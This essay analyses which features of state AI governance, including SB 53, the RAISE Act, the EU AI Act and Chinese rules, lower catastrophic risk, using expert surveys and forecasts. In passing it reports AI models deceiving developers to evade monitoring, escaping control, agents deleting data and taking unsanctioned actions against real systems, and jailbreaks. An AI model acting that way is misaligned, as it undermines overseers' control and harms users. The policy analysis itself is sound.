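# Which features of a state's AI governance lower catastrophic risk

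## What does it mean for a state's governance to lower catastrophic AI risk?

AI governance consists of the laws, public institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some states have passed laws aimed at the most capable systems, some rely on companies' promises, and many have focused mostly on privacy, discrimination or the content that chatbots produce. Only part of this work is relevant to catastrophic risk, which is the chance of very large-scale harm from misuse of AI, loss of control over it, or its use to seize power.

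A state's governance lowers catastrophic AI risk if it makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe than it would have been had the state acted differently. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, which is much of why the subject is difficult.

### The models and the companies

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the term by danger as well as capability. Its definition covers highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities that severely threaten public safety. The definition says "could" because developers cannot reliably predict which models will turn out to be dangerous, so precautions have to start before anyone knows. It excludes narrow systems, even harmful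 ones, such as a drug-discovery program that returned more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules.

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their wording was too loose for a statute. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead defines a frontier model by computing power, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Computing power is only a stand-in for capability, and the law requires a state department to review the definition every year from 2027.

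A developer is a company or other body that trains frontier models. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them gets its capabilities without the developer's monitoring. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within its own organization, before release or without any release. The term is useful because a model can escape control, or a spy can steal it, before any customer has used it. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only once third parties can use it, and it covers internal use separately. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

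### How large is a catastrophe?

The thresholds in use differ greatly. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

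The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, the public, and "superforecasters" with a strong record of prediction, uses a much higher threshold. Its May and June 2026 wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises, defined a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. At today's population, that is over 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the Californian figure.

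The panel gave estimates for two futures. If progress is slow and AI is still no more than a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert thought this 62% likely by 2050. So a "catastrophe" may be more likely than not or have a chance of only a few per cent, depending on how much harm the definition requires.

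The choice of threshold also affects which measures look useful. Panel members most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks, and they ranked deliberate weaponisation lower. A state could guard well against power-grid failures without reducing the risk of a pandemic. Neither threshold counts a seizure of power that kills few people. LEAP covered a similar outcome in a separate question, and the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, under rapid progress, two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

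These forecasts vary the pace of AI but don't hold governance constant, so nobody can use them to estimate how much a good law would lower the risk. The figures already include the effects of expected governance. Some forecasters gave low figures because they thought earlier, smaller disasters would push governments to adopt protective rules.

### From a law to a smaller hazard

A statute can make the world safer only through several steps. *Thinking Ahead, Looking Back* (Coglianese, 2013) describes these steps for regulation in general. An institution makes a rule, officials implement and enforce it, the firms it covers change their behaviour, and this change improves the condition that prompted the rule. Other factors also influence the result at every step.

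Suppose a state requires developers to test, before release, whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and to act on what they find. A developer hires biologists, who find that novices get much further with the model than without it. The developer then trains the model to refuse requests for such help, adds filters that block dangerous answers, restricts the riskiest functions to vetted laboratories and guards the weights more closely. Someone who would have succeeded with the model's help now fails or gives up, so the law has helped make an attack less likely.

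The law changed nothing if the developer would have run the same tests anyway. Anderljung and colleagues add that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape detection, that safeguards on a widely used model are hard to make robust, and that capabilities spread quickly to other actors. A novice whom one model refuses may get help from another, perhaps one whose developer the state cannot regulate.

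Since every link has to hold, the chances multiply, and a country gains little by improving a link that already works. In an invented example, the law has a 50% chance of making the developer do something it would not have done, the tests then have an 80% chance of catching the capability, the safeguards have a 70% chance of stopping the novice, and there is a 50% chance that the novice has no other source of help. The probability that the law prevents the attack is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 14%. Perfect tests would raise this only to 17.5%, while closing off the other sources of help would double it to 28%.

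Some measures can make a catastrophe less severe without making it less likely. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If a pathogen has been released, such an alert could let health officials begin tracing and isolating cases sooner.

### What is written, what is done and what results

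An observer can measure different points along this path. *Retrospective Analysis* (Coglianese, 2018) sorts the indicators into activities, behaviours and outcomes. Activities, or inputs, are the rule, budget and inspections that the state supplies. Behaviours are what the regulated firms do. Outcomes are changes in the problem. In the pathogen example, the duty to test is an input, the developer's tests and safeguards are behaviour, and the number and size of attacks are the outcome.

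Coglianese's *Listening · Learning · Leading* (2015) notes that the law on the books is almost never the same as the law in action, and that even perfect compliance may fail to improve the outcome. In its example of airport identity checks, passengers comply and feel safer, but a would-be terrorist can easily obtain false papers. An AI law could fail in the same way if it required developers to run tests that every dangerous model passes.

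Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the United States had a dedicated offshore drilling regulator, the Minerals Management Service, with rules and inspectors. According to *Listening · Learning · Leading*, its unannounced inspections had "plummeted", and it had never required independent testing of blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency, despite evidence of problems with them. The lax inspection would not have been apparent from the statutes. But a disaster does not necessarily mean that governance was bad, since an industry can have the accident its regulator was meant to prevent even if the regulator scores highly on every available measure.

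Texts are by far the easiest of these to collect, so governance indices, which score countries on their policies and institutions, rely heavily on them.

### Prediction without a record of catastrophes

Coglianese advises in The Regulatory Review that evaluators should measure the ultimate problem wherever they can. They cannot do this for catastrophic AI risk, because no AI system has caused deaths on anything like the LEAP scale. In mid-2026 the LEAP panel still treated even its smaller event as a future one. A statistical study of governance needs outcomes that differ between countries or years, but the number of such catastrophes is zero in every country and every year, so no statistical technique can relate them to governance.

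Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would provide little evidence about whether governance had lowered the risk. The median expert puts the risk by 2050 at 5% under rapid progress. If better governance halved it, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 95% to 97.5%, and someone looking back from 2050 on a quarter-century without a catastrophe could hardly tell which probability had applied. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also be a single event for the whole world, so it could not provide a separate observation for each country.

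There is better evidence from other industries. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied laws that require firms to make their own plans for reducing a risk, without prescribing the means or the end result. A law that obliges AI developers to write safety frameworks is similar in form. These frameworks are published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to Coglianese's summary, the study used data from more than 30,000 industrial facilities to compare changes in toxic emissions in American states with and without planning laws. The laws were associated with a 30% fall in emissions. Coglianese also cites an evaluation of federal safety rules for fruit juice, which found between 462 and 508 fewer juice-borne illnesses a year.

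The emissions result is somewhat encouraging for safety frameworks. The study was possible because factories release toxic substances routinely and in measurable amounts. But planning that reduces routine pollution may do little about rare explosions, which are a closer analogy for an AI catastrophe.

Saying that a feature of governance "predicts" lower catastrophic risk is therefore a weaker claim than the word suggests. The claim rests partly on a plausible path from the measure to the hazard. Observers can check at least some of the links in that path, such as whether developers changed what they do. The claim also rests on evidence from other industries, with the reservations above, and on expert judgement, including ratings of individual measures, though experts, like everyone else, lack a record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

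Less severe incidents may provide somewhat better evidence. From January 2027, SB 53 requires a yearly anonymised report on critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. However, a rise in reported incidents could mean more danger or just more honest reporting.

### Which states, and which features

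Laws reduce the hazard by changing what developers do, so the criteria matter most for states that have power over developers. A strict law on frontier training does not reduce the hazard if nobody trains frontier models in that country. The state where a developer has its headquarters and staff can inspect, fine or order it. A state that hosts large computing facilities can inspect the machines or cut off their power, wherever the company that rents them is based. As an example of a host government using its power, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the United States suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

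Other states can also lower the risk. A state with a large market can set conditions for selling there, and any government can prepare its hospitals for a pandemic. But the lack of a frontier law could be serious in a host state, while in a small state that imports AI it may add very little to the world's risk.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that regulation of frontier models needs at least safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a means of securing compliance. Seven more specific features are candidates for lowering catastrophic risk:

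- Binding rules are legal duties whose breach can bring a penalty or an order, and they may hold a developer to precautions that competition would tempt it to skip.
- Enforcement capacity is the staff, expertise, money, access to information and penalties with which a regulator can make those duties effective.
- Pre-deployment testing looks for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards while the developer can still hold a model back.
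- Laboratory security makes it harder for outsiders or employees to steal model weights or tamper with them.
- Transparency gives officials and independent researchers information about hazards that the developer might otherwise keep to itself.
- Halting power is a government's legal and practical ability to stop a training run, block a release or withdraw a model in use.
- Political will is a government's readiness to use its powers when doing so is costly, for instance against a company on which its economy or its armed forces depend.

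## Which AI rules bear on catastrophe, and which on present-day harms or content?

A state can have a capable regulator that enforces binding AI rules and still do little about catastrophic risk, because the rules address other problems. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, directed local authorities to sanction three popular consumer apps, Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, for failing to label AI-generated content. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, describes the sanctions as part of a shift from writing rules to enforcing them. But labelling AI-generated content does not affect whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

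### Three questions about a rule

A reader can sort most rules by asking which hazard the rule names, whether it applies to the few developers whose models could create that hazard, and whether it applies early enough to prevent irreversible harm.

Which hazard a rule covers matters because companies test for what the rule requires. A developer that must show that its model does not discriminate will measure discrimination. If its staff notice that the model is also good at virology, the rule does not require them to act. The statute's wording may not settle which hazards are covered, since a duty to ensure "safety" could cover nearly anything. Much then depends on the technical standard that lists the tests.

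Developers matter because training determines much of what a model can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that every system built on a model inherits the model's capabilities, and that no single application reveals them all. An employer or hospital that uses the model cannot remove those capabilities.

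Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program can appeal, and the employer can switch the program off. But nobody can recall a spreading pathogen, or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A rule against such hazards therefore has to apply before release, and before internal deployment if the danger is theft or loss of control. Many rules apply later than that. Schwab and colleagues mapped the provisions of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no frontier developer. Prohibitions there concerned how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do, so regulators have to wait for harm before they can enforce them.

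The three questions identify what a rule is for but not whether anyone follows it, so a rule can pass all three and still be weak. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, concerns the security of frontier models and encourages developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release, but participation is voluntary.

### The two halves of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one set of duties for "high-risk" AI systems and another, confusingly similar in name, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

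Systems are classed as "high-risk" by their use, and the listed uses include education, employment and law enforcement. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists the duties of a high-risk system's provider: managing its risks, governing its data, documenting it, providing for human oversight and monitoring it once it is on the market. For software that ranks job applicants, the hazard is an unfair decision. The duties fall mainly on the company that supplies the software, which may have built it on a frontier model that another company trained. The checks come before the software goes on sale, but by then the underlying model already exists and may have other users.

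The systemic-risk duties fall on developers and depend on the size and capability of the model itself. All providers of general-purpose models must supply documentation and address copyright, and those whose models carry systemic risk have further duties. Developers may use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code singles out four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of human behaviour. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

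In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. This delay does not show that Europe became much less safe from catastrophe, because it concerned the high-risk schedule, while the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

However, the Act's high-risk list also includes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. The LEAP forecasters thought errors in such infrastructure were a likely cause of an event that kills 50 people, so the delay may matter somewhat at that threshold, but it matters very little for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

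### What China's regulators test for

China has required tests before public launch since August 2023, when the CAC's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must first complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), the provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

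An April 2025 national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out a procedure for meeting these aims. The provider first documents that its training data and labelling complied with the rules and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the service. The model must then pass tests for 31 risks in content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A February 2024 draft had also called on providers to pay attention to longer-term risks, including self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to return to that idea and add tests for catastrophic risk.

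Chinese AI developers spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content, according to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In the interview, for ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, he also said that the required tests do not include cyber capabilities.

The Chinese system does well on two of the three counts. It covers the companies that build the country's strongest models, at least when they serve the public, and applies before launch. It falls short on the third because it does not target catastrophic hazards.

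Other binding Chinese rules have less bearing on catastrophic risk. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and the labels must remain when the content is downloaded. The labels address deception, and they apply only after a model has produced something. July 2026 rules on humanlike companion services require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and ban virtual intimate relationships for minors. These rules may well protect people from present-day harms.

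Chinese officials have also begun to plan for much worse events. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued guidelines on emergencies in generative AI services. The guidelines define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Under them, providers should prepare for incidents, monitor inputs and outputs, respond quickly and review what went wrong. Much of this would make an emergency less severe, but the guidelines do not set out tests for whether a new model is dangerous.

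The committee addresses the gravest hazards most directly in its general guidance. Its 2025 framework covered weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the committee warns of automated, large-scale cyberattacks and recursively self-improving AI that might develop in ways people can neither foresee nor control. But the earlier versions were non-binding, and the committee presents the new one as a way to build consensus on good practice.

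Not every Chinese project with "AI safety" in its name concerns catastrophic hazards. In 2026 the government began work on a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for large models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the concerns behind it include data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

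AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news summary that draws on Bloomberg, describes planned standards that would address AI escaping human control, but gives no timetable. For now, China's binding pre-launch check mostly covers content, and its documents on catastrophe are non-binding guidance.

### A law written for frontier developers

By contrast, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, has little to do with content or hiring. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe in detail how they will find out whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk through misuse or loss of control, and what safeguards they will use. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. The text is nearly identical to California's SB 53, but the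 maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, compared with $1 million in California.

The Act names the relevant hazards and applies to the relevant companies. Its timing is less certain, because each developer writes its own framework and so has much control over when to test and which results should delay a release. The Act also does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The table applies the three questions to the main provisions.

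| Provision | Hazard | Frontier developers covered? | Early enough? | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Unfair or unsafe decisions in areas such as hiring and policing | Only if they supply such systems | Before sale, but after the model exists | Present-day harm |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Yes | Largely | Catastrophe |
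| China, 2023 measures and the 31-risk standard | Political content, discrimination, unfair dealing, unreliability | Yes, if they serve the public | Before public launch, but not before internal use | Content and present-day harm |
| China, labelling rules | Deception by synthetic content | Yes, along with online platforms | No, they apply to outputs | Content |
| China, emergency guidelines | Cyberattacks, tampering and many lesser incidents | Yes, as guidance for service providers | Partly, with much of the effort after launch | Both |
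| China, Framework 3.0 | A wide range, including cyberattacks and loss of control | Yes, as guidance | Yes, since it covers research and development | Both |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Yes, the large ones | Depends on the developer's framework | Catastrophe |

### Could a content regulator catch a dangerous capability?

One might object that the table is unfair to China. China has run a model registry since 2023, with tests before launch, and its companies are used to complying. It may therefore be better placed to deal with a dangerous model than a state with none of this.

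In *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could extend its security assessment from content to capabilities without any new legal theory. The "moment" in the title is the arrival of a Chinese model that can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos. To assess capabilities, Beijing would need only new standards on what triggers a review and what evidence developers must file. By April 2025, 346 generative AI services had already gone through the filing system.

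Sheehan thinks the CAC would respond by adding cyber tests to the existing ones. He contrasts this with Washington, where officials spent April to July 2026 working out which agency was in charge. He also recalls that in 2023 Chinese companies held models back for three to six months while regulators worked out the new rules and the first approvals, so the state has shown that it can delay a release. At least until a year or two ago, the CAC called companies' policy staff in for weekly meetings. Probably the best evidence for the argument is from mid-2026, when the developer MiniMax had to add safeguards against writing malicious code during a CAC campaign on AI applications. In that case, a content regulator used its existing powers against a cyber hazard.

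At least four things would have to change before the present system could reliably catch a Chinese developer's model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

The tests would have to be of a different kind. A content test checks whether a model's answers are acceptable, so a model that declines to discuss pathogens does well on it. A capability test has to establish what the model could do for someone who gets past the refusal. Zhang and colleagues describe three methods: questions that probe dangerous knowledge, long tasks that the model carries out as an agent, and experiments that compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. They suggest that regulators could require developers to run the frontier-risk tests of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and report the results. The work requires biologists and security specialists, whom a content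 regulator has had little reason to hire. It is also hard because the science of measuring such capabilities is immature in China and elsewhere, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted.

The point at which the rules apply would also have to change. The 2023 measures apply when a company offers a service to the Chinese public and exclude research and internal tools, so a developer does not have to file anything during internal deployment.

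Updates are another gap. Sheehan says companies do not file again for every release, and the registry lists far fewer models from developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba than they have posted online. A version that nobody tested could be the first with a dangerous capability. Hogue-Spears therefore lists, among the necessary additions, tighter controls after a model is retrained or connected to new tools.

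Finally, someone would have to act on a bad result. Zhang and colleagues propose that a developer should get its registration only if it has a safety framework that sets capability thresholds and the precautions for each. For open-weight models, the decision has to come before publication, because anyone can then download the weights. In mid-2026 the government did not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a staff essay with the same title as the interview. Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, had just come out with no sign of close scrutiny.

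The registry, the lines of communication and the habit of compliance would therefore carry over, which could save months. The tests and the specialists are harder to build, and they would have to be developed separately. A test that isn't designed to detect a capability has almost no chance of finding it, even if the rest of the regulatory system works well.

Experience elsewhere also suggests that older regulatory systems do not adapt on their own. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Any duties these jurisdictions impose fall mostly on the companies and public bodies that the old regimes already covered, such as deployers and online platforms, rather than on model developers. China has an advantage here because its system already covers developers. But a state evidently does not need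 a content regime to act quickly. The United States had no such registry, and by Hogue-Spears's account it still assembled three ways of controlling the release of powerful models in one month, June 2026.

A fair assessment would credit China's filing system as capacity, and would hold back credit for testing until the required tests include dangerous capabilities.

### Can the two kinds of harm be separated?

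Some people reject sorting AI rules this way because they think present-day harms and catastrophes have the same causes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a large group of mostly Chinese experts, describes AI risks that accumulate, interact and amplify one another as models spread through workplaces and social networks.

Some present-day harms and catastrophic risks have the same causes. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became popular in China in early 2026, the national computer emergency response team warned that it might misread a user's instructions and delete emails or important production data. Lost email is a mundane harm, but an agent that does something its user never intended is also a small case of lost control. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which agents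 took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. In a different kind of example, from Schwab and colleagues, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, so the developers who can prevent this present-day harm are also the ones who would have to prevent a catastrophe.

If this is right, a state that forces companies to fix everyday failures also helps to address large ones, and its regulators gain experience on cases where mistakes are survivable.

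Harms with the same cause may need different remedies. A company can restore deleted emails from a backup and compensate its customers, so a rule that applies after the harm may be enough. The World Internet Conference report makes a similar distinction, although it emphasizes how risks interact. It recommends prompt containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and the means to shut a system down.

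The three questions apply to provisions rather than harms, so one provision can bear on both catastrophic risk and present-day harms. A duty on developers to test whether their agents stay within instructions would protect people's emails and also reduce the risk of losing control of a more capable agent. An audit of hiring software for bias would address only present-day harms.

This reply seems right for weapons and cyberattacks, where there is usually an identifiable release to act before. It is less convincing for slow changes, such as the gradual effects on employment and education that the World Internet Conference report describes, because there is no single date after which it is too late to act. It also fits poorly with the use of AI to seize power. A government that decides what every chatbot may say about politics can use that control to entrench itself, so political censorship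 may well add to this part of catastrophic risk rather than being irrelevant to it.

### Measures outside AI law

Some of the most relevant measures do not mention AI. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. A law requiring this screening does not apply to AI developers, but it makes it harder for a novice with good instructions to produce a working virus, whether the instructions came from a domestic model, a foreign one or an open-weight model that no government can withdraw. For measures like this, the relevant question is whether the rule applies to whoever controls a step that the attacker cannot easily skip, rather than whether it applies to developers.

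Cyber defence works similarly. Executive Order 14409 also tells the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches, which would make attacks using any model less effective. When the United States cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers, which in AI were best known for restricting chip sales.

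## What do experts expect each kind of measure to achieve?

Audits, incident reports and DNA-order screening could all plausibly make a catastrophe less likely. There have been no AI catastrophes from which to measure how much each would help, so researchers have asked experts instead. Four recent studies did this with different questions, and the findings of two seem to conflict on audits.

### The measures with the broadest support

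*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

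The researchers picked out eight measures that did well on both tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed, across the four kinds of risk.

| Measure | Share who agreed | Closest feature of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Transparency |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% | Pre-deployment testing |
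| Third-party audit before deployment | 62–87% | Pre-deployment testing |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Transparency |
| Outside review of how the company tests | 63–83% | Pre-deployment testing |
| Internal risk management, such as a chief risk officer | 59–79% | None, as it concerns the company's own organization |
| Red lines set by a third party, with an immediate halt if a model crosses them | 51–78% | Halting power, in part |
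| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% | None, as it is a safeguard on the model |

Almost two-thirds of the participants included third-party audits in their ten measures. Under the survey's definition, a government or an independent body can act as the auditor and can train the model further to see what it can do. Participants who favoured incident reporting compared it to the system in aviation, and several wanted it to include near misses.

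These percentages show how many experts agree, not how large an effect they expect. If 87% of experts agree that audits would effectively reduce a risk, they might expect audits to reduce it by 5% or by 50%. They also may not want a law on audits, since the researchers didn't ask about costs.

The ranges also mix catastrophic risks with present-day harms. Advanced information security got mixed ratings, probably in part because stolen model weights have little to do with present-day harms such as biased decisions. Those ratings are therefore weak evidence against laboratory security as a defence against catastrophe.

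### Why another panel put audits near the bottom

In January and February 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that the panel found incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, the most promising. The panel found mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising.

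The two panels answered different questions. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. The RAND panel considered how desirable and how feasible each approach was in the United States, and it thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for five to ten years. Both panels could be right, because an audit can be an excellent idea if a competent regulator runs it and still be a poor prospect in a country that has no such regulator and whose legislature is unlikely to create one.

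The word "feasible" also meant different things. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, participants could mark a measure as not feasible if the science or technology behind it was too immature. At least 91% of participants considered each of the 27 measures feasible in this sense. A participant could therefore consider audits feasible but expect no government to require them.

This probably explains most of the conflict, but perhaps not all of it. The RAND panel was unsure whether most of the categories were desirable, so its doubts were not only about politics. The groups also had different members, and 24 is a small sample.

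Both groups favoured disclosure, but by different means. Romanosky and colleagues suggest well-structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they look for flaws in a model. Uuk's participants gave a high rating to a duty to report. Both approaches bring information about hazards out of the company, and they may depend less on a strong regulator than audits do.

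### Judging a state where the assumption fails

Uuk and colleagues had participants assume a legal duty and a competent regulator, so their survey cannot show whether binding rules or enforcement capacity matter less than audits. The ratings describe what a measure could do in a well-governed state, and how well they apply to a real country depends on how far those assumptions hold there.

A state's ability to carry out measures can change which one is expected to lower risk more, as an invented example shows. Suppose a well-run audit regime would lower some risk by 40%, and a well-run incident-reporting regime would lower it by 20%. In a state with an excellent regulator, each has a 90% chance of working as intended, so the expected reductions are 36% for audits and 18% for reporting. In a state with few qualified auditors and nobody who can check their work, audits have a 10% chance of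 working and reporting has a 60% chance, so the expected reductions are 4% and 12%.

In the example, an audit that misses a danger does no harm. In practice, it could increase the risk if officials approve the release of a dangerous model because the model passed.

Survey participants' comments indicate where measures are most likely to fail. They said that auditors have no standard methods for evaluating models, and that the quality of an audit depends on the auditor's independence and expertise. They worried that company staff who assess their own model have an interest in releasing it. Several said that a measure's effectiveness depended on significant "ifs". Uuk and colleagues concede that they may therefore have overestimated the practical effect of some measures.

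New York's RAISE Act deserves less credit than the experts' 70–86% support for risk assessments might suggest, unless someone outside the company checks the developer's work. That support also does not extend to China's pre-launch assessment, which lacks the tests for dangerous capabilities included in the measure the experts rated.

### Safeguards against an AI-assisted epidemic

Unlike agreement ratings, forecasts with and without a measure can show how much it would lower a risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people.

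The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if a set of safeguards was also in place. On these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. If these annual risks held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline, 12% with the added AI risk and no safeguards, and 4% with the safeguards.

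The safeguards came as a bundle with three parts:

- Frontier models had to be proprietary, with weights that the public could not download.
- Developers had to protect these models against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions.
- Major economies had to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders for anything suspicious.

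The condition that weights stay closed is easy to overlook, because the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* mentions only "LLM safeguards" and mandatory screening. Without closed weights, protection against jailbreaks is much less useful, because someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to drop its restrictions. A state that requires strong safeguards but lets its developers publish the weights of their best models has not adopted the measures the experts rated.

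The 0.4% applies to all three parts together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Screening alone might lower the risk to 0.5%, in which case a government could get most of the benefit without any AI law. Or screening alone might leave the risk at 1.1%, because attackers would find a supplier that doesn't screen, and most of the benefit would come from the restrictions on models. The published result is consistent with both possibilities, but they imply very different assessments of a country that has only one of the three parts, as is usually the case.

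The screening requirement also covers the major economies, so no single state can deliver it. According to *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a proposal from the American think tank IFP, roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Two decades of voluntary measures have not achieved this. Researchers who posed as attackers found that a determined person can still get hazardous sequences by ordering from suppliers that screen badly or not at all.

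The United States relied on largely voluntary screening for decades. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes a policy that had no binding enforcement mechanism and produced federal guidance only twice, ten years apart. The Biden administration then made federal funding conditional on buying from suppliers that complied with its screening framework, and a Trump administration order emphasised enforcement and wider coverage. A funding condition falls short of the legal requirement in the forecast because it influences buyers who depend on federal money, but an attacker with private money can ignore it.

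### The risk that remains

While the biorisk study covered one hazard and a specific set of safeguards, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered 24 risks without specifying the safeguards. This Delphi study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk in their field, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

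They did this for two scenarios for the next five years. In one, governments and companies carried on as they were and added no AI-specific measures. In the other, they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

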